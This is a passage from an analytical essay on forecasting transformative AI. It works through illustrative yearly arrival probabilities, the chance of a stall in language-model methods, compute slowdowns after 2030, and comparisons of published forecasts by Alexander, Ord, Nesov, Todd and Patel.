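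If a stall disappointed investors and investment fell, the field would lose the growth that Alexander's three-year figure assumes. As an illustration, suppose research effort has been doubling every three years, and each doubling of all the research ever done brings the same chance of success. If that growth continued, the field would do as much research in the next three years as in its whole history, which on Alexander's figures gives a 25% chance of an advance as large as language models. If effort stopped growing, the same amount of research would take 4.3 years. At half of today's effort it would take almost nine years, and at a quarter it would take 17.

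### Data centres already built

Five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT, and Alexander says companies spent most of that time scaling up, which they would not have to do again. If someone found a new method in 2030, any leading company willing to commit to it could quickly provide enough compute to train models the size of a human brain. At fourfold growth a year, five years of scaling multiplies compute by about 1,000, and a company that already had the chips could skip most of those years. Byrnes adds that companies also had to train many people to run big training jobs, and those people are now available.

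The delay also had causes other than hardware. ChatGPT depended on training with human ratings, which Alexander lists as a separate advance. The original transformer needed too much memory to handle long texts efficiently, and researchers found the first practical remedy in 2019. Byrnes guesses in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* that tuning software to the hardware can make a hasty first version up to 20 times as efficient. He also notes that chips have presumably become better suited to transformers since 2019, so a new method might run less well on them.

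A delay of one to three years therefore seems more likely than a few months or another five years. If the new method were found in 2029, powerful systems would probably arrive between 2030 and 2032.

Existing chips would also help researchers recognise a good method. Many past improvements to pretraining helped more in larger runs, according to Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, so small tests can underrate an idea. While language models are improving, a company has better uses for its largest clusters than testing unproven ideas. Once the models stop improving, those clusters lose much of their value for training, and the company gives up less by running a large test. Alexander predicts a few months of confusion while companies try the proposals they already have. He expects progress to then resume where language models left off, at about the same rate.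 That seems optimistic, since it assumes one of those proposals works.

### A slow recovery

Alexander's own list includes a gap of 43 years, from the multi-layer perceptron in 1967 to modern deep learning in 2010. Someone who applied his rule in 1976, nine years into that gap, would have estimated a 25% chance of an equally large advance by 1979. The advance took another 34 years. The rule gave a 21% chance of a wait at least that long (9 ÷ 43), so the delay doesn't refute it, but a forecast that allows for such a delay is little basis for confidence about dates.

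Aviation shows how a shortage of money can make a stall permanent. In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, Alexander describes how the airspeed record rose through three or four generations of technology, each replacing the last as it reached its limits. The record then stopped at about 3,500 km/h because nobody had enough reason to pay for the next generation. AI has far more commercial uses than very fast aircraft do, so a permanent halt is unlikely. But a technical limit on language models could cut revenue and investment just when companies needed to pay for a search for a new approach.

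A crash in AI investment would leave most of the chips in place and probably make them cheap to rent, which would help a small team with a promising idea. If Byrnes is right that a new method would need little compute, the loss of large investors would hardly matter. If the method needs a lot of compute, the advantage of cheap chips would not last. A 15-year search would outlast today's chips, and much of the computing capacity would have to be rebuilt.

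Algorithms can still improve without more chips. Epoch AI's *How Fast Can Algorithms Advance Capabilities* gives the example of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model whose final training run took 2.8 million chip-hours. Meta's Llama 3.1-405B took 30.8 million, on more powerful chips. But the techniques that helped DeepSeek most work best at large scale. Small groups could therefore make language models cheaper during a long stall without making the best ones much better.

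A recovery of this kind would probably be easy to see coming. Continual learning, for example, might work badly at first and improve over several years, with companies selling each version. People would have time to adapt, unlike in Byrnes's scenario.

One commenter on Byrnes's essay thought that without the success of language models, there was no compelling reason to expect a much better method within 5 or 10 years. Neuroscientists have long studied the brain and still have not found its core algorithm. Another commenter pointed out that researchers can now afford many experiments on the scale of a human brain. A training run with roughly as many calculations as a brain performs in a lifetime cost about $200,000 in 2025, and might cost $30,000 by 2030. This commenter gave AGI about a 20% chance of arriving within ten years if progress fizzled out, depending on how that happened.

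Alexander's rule gives a similar answer after adjusting for advances that fall short of AGI. It gives a 38% chance of an advance as large as deep learning within ten years. If half of such advances were enough for AGI, the chance of a sufficient one would be 19%, before subtracting anything for lost funding or the time needed to develop the method.

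## How early arrival and a stall fit in one forecast

A forecaster can give transformative AI a good chance of arriving by 2030 and still think a stall is more likely than not, because a stall can happen in the futures where transformative AI has not arrived first. The examples below show the arithmetic, using illustrative yearly chances and starting weights. Each calculation starts in January 2027.

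### A yearly chance that falls after 2030

Suppose transformative AI has a 12% chance of arriving each year, starting in 2027, if it hasn't arrived already. The chance that it hasn't arrived after four years is 0.88^4, or about 60%, so the chance that it arrives by the end of 2030 is about 40%. The median arrival year is 2032, and the 90th percentile is 2045.

Now suppose the growth of compute, money and staff slows at the end of 2030, and the yearly chance of arrival drops to 4%. The first four years are unchanged, so the chance of arrival by then is still 40%, but the median moves to 2035 and the 90th percentile to about 2074. This forecaster can consistently give a 40% chance of arrival by the end of 2030 and a 60% chance of a stall first.

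A drop to a third is roughly consistent with one estimate of compute growth. Nesov's *Slowdown After 2028* projects that training compute will grow three to four times more slowly after 2027–2029, so about six years' worth of scaling at the earlier pace would take another 20 to 25 years. If the yearly chance of arrival fell in proportion, it would go from 12% to 3% or 4%. The fall would be smaller if algorithms kept improving at their present rate.

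### Two hypotheses about current methods

The yearly chance of arrival can also fall while compute keeps growing at the same rate, because each year without arrival is evidence that the problem is hard. Suppose a forecaster gives equal weight to two hypotheses. In the first, current methods are enough for transformative AI, and the chance of arrival is 20% a year. In the second, current methods stall before reaching it, and the chance is 3% a year.

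The chance of no arrival by the end of 2030 is 0.8^4, or 41%, on the first hypothesis and 0.97^4, or 89%, on the second. The average is 65%, which leaves a 35% chance of arrival. If nothing has arrived by then, the forecaster should also change the weights:

probability that current methods suffice = (0.5 × 0.41) ÷ (0.5 × 0.41 + 0.5 × 0.89) = 32%

| At the start of the year, if nothing has arrived | Probability that current methods suffice | Chance of arrival that year |
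|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 50% | 11.5% |
| 2028 | 45% | 10.7% |
| 2029 | 40% | 9.9% |
| 2030 | 36% | 9.1% |
| 2031 | 32% | 8.4% |
| 2036 | 15% | 5.6% |

Over the four years from January 2027, the median date also moves eight years later, from 2034 to 2042, and the range from the 10th to the 90th percentile widens from 52 years to 62. The AI Futures Project made a similar point when a reader asked whether another year of data would make its forecast more certain. The group replied that it should on average, but that if arrival starts to look later, the uncertainty spreads over more years, partly because compute and staff will be growing more slowly by then.

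Four years without transformative AI should change a forecast more if the first hypothesis gave arrival a higher chance. If the yearly chance under that hypothesis were 40% instead of 20%, the chance of arrival by the end of 2030 would be 87%. After four years without arrival, the hypothesis's weight would fall from 50% to 13%, and the overall yearly chance would fall from 21.5% to 7.7%. People who are very confident about the next few years should therefore expect to change their forecasts a great deal if they are wrong.

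A forecast based only on AI's long history would hardly change after a few more years without transformative AI. Open Philanthropy examined a forecast based on Laplace's rule, which starts by treating all possible success rates as equally likely and lowers the estimate after each failure. After n failures, the chance that the next attempt succeeds is 1 ÷ (n + 2). If each year since 1956, when AI research got its name, counts as an attempt, the chance is about 1.4% for 2027 and, if transformative AI still hasn't arrived, about 1.3% for 2031.

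Open Philanthropy found severe problems with this calculation and replaced the rule with a family of similar ones, to be narrowed down using common sense and comparisons to other cases. One weakness of the simple version is that it gives a year in the 1960s as much weight as 2027, when far more people and chips will be at work. The two-hypothesis forecast changes faster because one of its hypotheses is a specific claim about the late 2020s, so evidence from those years can count against it.

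### A new method after a stall

The 3% in the second hypothesis covers everything that might follow a stall, including the discovery of a new method. Some people would put that chance much higher. 80,000 Hours notes that fundamental advances such as deep learning and the transformer have come about every ten years, which implies a chance of a little under 10% a year. Alexander's waiting-time rule gives about 9% a year over the next three years.

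If, under the second hypothesis, there is a 9% chance each year of discovering a new method that works at full strength immediately, the probability of arrival by the end of 2030 rises from 35% to 45%. If the method takes two years to scale up, the discovery must come before the end of 2028 to count, and the probability rises only to 38%.

| If current methods stall | Arrival by the end of 2030 | Median | Chance in 2031, if nothing has arrived |
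|---|---|---|---|
| 3% a year, from all causes | 35% | 2034 | 8.4% |
| 9% a year for a new method, no delay | 45% | 2031 | 13.1% |
| 9% a year, two years to scale up | 38% | 2032 | 12.6% |
| 4.5% a year, two years to scale up | 34% | 2034 | 9.3% |

The last row halves the yearly chance, assuming that only half of such advances are enough for transformative AI. The result is almost the same as with the plain 3%, so a forecaster who thinks 3% is too low has to believe that one large advance will probably be enough.

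The 9% rows also depend on researchers already looking hard for an alternative in 2027, which is unlikely while language models keep improving. The possibility of a new method therefore adds little to the forecast chance of arrival before 2031. It matters much more for the 2030s, when whether researchers find one determines if a stall in language models delays arrival by a few years or by decades.

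### What published forecasts imply

Published forecasts seldom state a yearly chance, but any two points on a forecast curve give an average:

yearly chance = 1 − (probability left at the later date ÷ probability left at the earlier date)^(1 ÷ years between)

Ord's figures, for example, imply an 80% chance that transformative AI will not have arrived by March 2031 and a 50% chance that it will not have arrived by 2038. If it has not arrived by the start of a given year in between, the average chance that it arrives during that year is 1 − (50 ÷ 80)^(1/7), or about 6.5%.

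| Forecaster | Forecast | Average yearly chance |
|---|---|---|
| Nesov, early 2026 | Median 2032 or 2033 | 10% until 2032, then notably lower |
| Todd, October 2026 | 40% in the next few years, 30% later but before 2036, 30% for everything else | About 16% to the end of 2029, 11% from 2030 to 2035 |
| Alexander, undated | 25% by 2027, 50% by 2034, 75% by 2045 | About 6% from 2028 to 2045 |
| Ord, March 2026 | 10% within 3 years, 20% within 5, median 2038, 90% within 100 years | 3.5%, then 5.7%, then 6.5%, then 1.8% |

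Nesov's forecast is structured like the first example. He expects AGI to come mostly from breakthroughs that more compute makes possible, so the yearly chance rises and falls with how fast compute grows. A 10% chance each year from 2027 gives a 34% chance by the end of 2030 and 47% by the end of 2032, which fits his median. He also thinks a lasting ban becomes more likely if AGI has not arrived by 2035–2045, which is part of the reason his forecast has a long tail.

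Todd, writing for 80,000 Hours, describes the same structure, saying that the yearly chance drops substantially if AI cannot contribute to AI research by 2028–2032. But his numbers imply a less steep fall. If his fast scenario ends with 2029, the yearly chance then falls by about a third. If it runs through 2030, the figures imply 12% a year until then and 13% a year from 2031 to 2035, so the chance does not fall. He says the three shares can easily move by 25 percentage points from one day to the next, so they cannot settle how steeply the chance falls. They do suggest that he sees a good chance of arrival in the early 2030s even if the fast scenario does not happen.

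The figures in Alexander's Astral Codex Ten post look more like two hypotheses. A quarter of the probability falls by the end of 2027, and after that the yearly chance stays close to 6% for 18 years. Someone who thinks AI may be very close, and otherwise has little idea when it will come, would give figures like these. He mentions a compute shortage around 2028 as a reason for later dates, but his figures have no visible dip. He also describes a scenario with AGI in 2031 as his most likely, which is hard to reconcile with figures that put much more probability on each year before 2028 than on each year after it.

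Ord's yearly chance of transformative AI arriving is still rising in the 2030s and falls only later. A mixture of early, middling and very late forecasts, like the one he favours in his Forethought essay, produces a curve with this shape. He puts more probability on the seven years after March 2031 than on the five years before, so "by 2030 or not for a long time" would be an inaccurate summary of his forecast.

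Wiblin gives no percentages, but his reasoning includes both structures. He expects a shortage of chips and memory to slow progress after 2030. He is also unsure whether present training methods can produce all the skills that automated AI research needs. Some of that uncertainty will resolve over time even if chip production never slows.

The two parts of Patel's old forecast are the hardest to reconcile. In June 2025 he wrote for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025) that the yearly probability of AGI "craters" after 2030, when companies can no longer multiply their training compute and the easy algorithmic improvements run out. He also gave a 50% chance that by 2032 AI would learn any white-collar job as easily as a person does. If the yearly chance fell to 4% starting in 2031, reaching 50% by the end of 2032 would require a 46% chance by the end of 2030, or an average of more than 10% a year from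 June 2025. Yet in the same post he found it hard to see how AI could learn like that within the next few years. Perhaps he expected most of the chance to come just before 2030, or "craters" was too strong a word. He has since moved to an earlier date.

Kokotajlo's reply to that post describes a pattern missing from both examples. He gave even odds of such learning by the end of 2028, because he expected automated programmers to speed up research and bring forward advances that would otherwise take until 2032. The yearly chance would then rise as AI improves, before any shortage could lower it, and his January 2026 curve has this shape.

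Some forecasts put even more probability on the next few years. *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, a post skeptical of such confidence, discusses Abram Demski's estimate of about 50% for rapidly self-improving general intelligence by 2029. In the two-hypothesis example, even complete certainty that current methods suffice gives only 49% by the end of 2029. Reaching 50% from a January 2027 start therefore requires giving current methods, if they suffice, a yearly chance of success above 20%. If that chance were 40%, a 60% probability that current methods suffice would be enough. The post argues that people this confident have mostly failed to explain how AI's new abilities will lead to AGI.

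### Whether 2030 is the right boundary

Forecasters give different dates for the drop in the yearly chance, and no single event in 2030 would cause it. Patel and Wiblin use 2030, while Todd gives a range from 2028 to 2032. Nesov expects the years with the highest chance to last until 2032, because researchers will still be finding the easier improvements that the last big increase in compute makes possible. The table shows the first example with the drop from 12% to 4% moved to other dates.

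| When the yearly chance drops | Arrival by the end of 2030 | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 2028 | 29% | 2039 | 2079 |
| After 2030 | 40% | 2035 | 2074 |
| After 2032 | 40% | 2032 | 2070 |
| Gradually, from 12% in 2029 to 4% in 2033 | 39% | 2034 | 2073 |

A gradual drop gives almost the same result as a sudden one, so using a round date for convenience does no harm. The timing of the drop matters more. Moving it four years earlier delays the median by seven years, from 2032 to 2039, because the yearly chance is three times as high before the drop as after it. A forecaster who says "this decade or much later" should therefore be able to explain why compute will slow in 2030 and not in 2028 or 2032. The evidence about chip factories supports a slowdown somewhere in that range but doesn't show which year.

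### When the hypotheses overlap

AI built with current methods may fall short of transformative AI but still do enough AI research to find the methods that replace them. Suppose the forecaster gives this hypothesis a weight of 30%, with a 12% yearly chance of arrival if it is true. That leaves 40% for the hypothesis that current methods suffice and 30% for a plain stall. The chance of arrival by the end of 2030 is then 39%. The yearly chance falls from 12.5% to 10.2% over the four years, more slowly than in the two-hypothesis version.

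A shortage of compute and a failure of method can also happen together. In the two-hypothesis example, four years without arrival lower the yearly chance from 11.5% to 8.4%. If slower compute growth then cuts the chance under each hypothesis to a third of its earlier value, the yearly chance drops to 2.8%, and the January 2027 median moves from 2034 to 2041. The 35% chance of early arrival doesn't change. This combination fits Patel's wording better than either cause alone, and it is quite plausible, since a technical limit would reduce the revenue that pays for chips.

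The forecast should also account for a deliberate pause, which Todd and Alexander both leave out of their figures. For example, a one-in-five chance of a pause that would delay arrival past 2030 would lower a 35% chance of arrival by the end of 2030 to 28%.

### What would count against such a forecast

A forecast that allows for both early arrival and a long stall may seem impossible to refute, because it gives AI a good chance of arriving in 2029 but also allows for nothing having arrived by 2045. Ord points out that forecasters who name a single year face the opposite danger, because people dismiss them, and perhaps everyone associated with them, as discredited when that year passes.

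Arrival dates can test these forecasts, but only slowly, and an early arrival would be stronger evidence than no arrival. The LEAP experts' answers imply a roughly 7% chance of arrival before 2031, compared with the two-hypothesis forecaster's 35%. If both meant the same event, arrival by then would favour the forecaster by a factor of five (35 ÷ 7), while no arrival would favour the experts by a factor of only 1.4 (93 ÷ 65).

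The separate hypotheses are easier to test because they imply different things about the next two years. The first two rows of this table follow from the illustrative figures, and the others are reasonable guesses about what to expect under each hypothesis.

| | If current methods suffice | If current methods stall |
|---|---|---|
| Transformative AI by the end of 2027 | 20% | 3% |
| Transformative AI by the end of 2028 | 36% | 6% |
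| Programming and mathematics, 2027–2028 | Rapid progress | Rapid progress, at least at first |
| Month-long office projects with disorganised files | Success rises well above today's 3% during 2027 and becomes common in 2028 | Individual steps improve, but complete successes stay rare |
| AI-run shops and cafés | Losses shrink with each new model in 2027, and some make a profit by the end of 2028 | New models keep losing money through poor planning |
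| Combined revenue of the leading AI companies | At least $300 billion a year by autumn 2027 and $900 billion by autumn 2028 | Growth falls below threefold a year as companies run out of checkable work to automate |

More mathematical proofs would do little to distinguish the two hypotheses, since both predict them. Revenue is a middling test. The figures in the table are based on revenue continuing to triple each year from about $100 billion in autumn 2026, but automating checkable work could sustain that growth for a while even if AI never learned to do anything else. The office projects and the businesses are better tests because they involve the kind of work on which the hypotheses differ.

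In his post, Patel gives even odds that by 2028 AI will be able to do his small company's taxes as well as a competent manager could in a week, including finding receipts on different websites and emailing people for missing invoices. This is another useful test because the outcome is clear, the job is long, and much of the difficulty is in noticing what is missing. Success would be good evidence that progress in programming carries over to ordinary office work, though accounts are easier to check than most business decisions.

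A result of this kind can change a forecast more than several years without transformative AI. Suppose the chance of a profitable AI-run shop by the end of 2028 is 60% if current methods suffice and 15% if they stall. A forecaster who starts at even odds and has seen no transformative AI by then should put the chance that current methods suffice at 40%. A profitable shop would raise that to 73% and put the chance of arrival in 2029 at about 15%. Without one, the figures would be 24% and about 7%. The lack of a profitable shop counts against current methods about as much as four years without transformative AI.

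The drop in the first example is harder to check by 2028, because it depends on a slowdown in compute growth that has not yet happened. But chip factories take years to build, so the orders that chipmakers place in 2027 and 2028 should give a fair idea of how fast compute can grow around 2030.

A forecaster can make this kind of forecast checkable by publishing the chance that transformative AI arrives in each of the next ten years, along with the results that would raise or lower those chances. Readers can then tell whether a lower chance for 2031 than for 2027 was part of the original forecast or an excuse added later.
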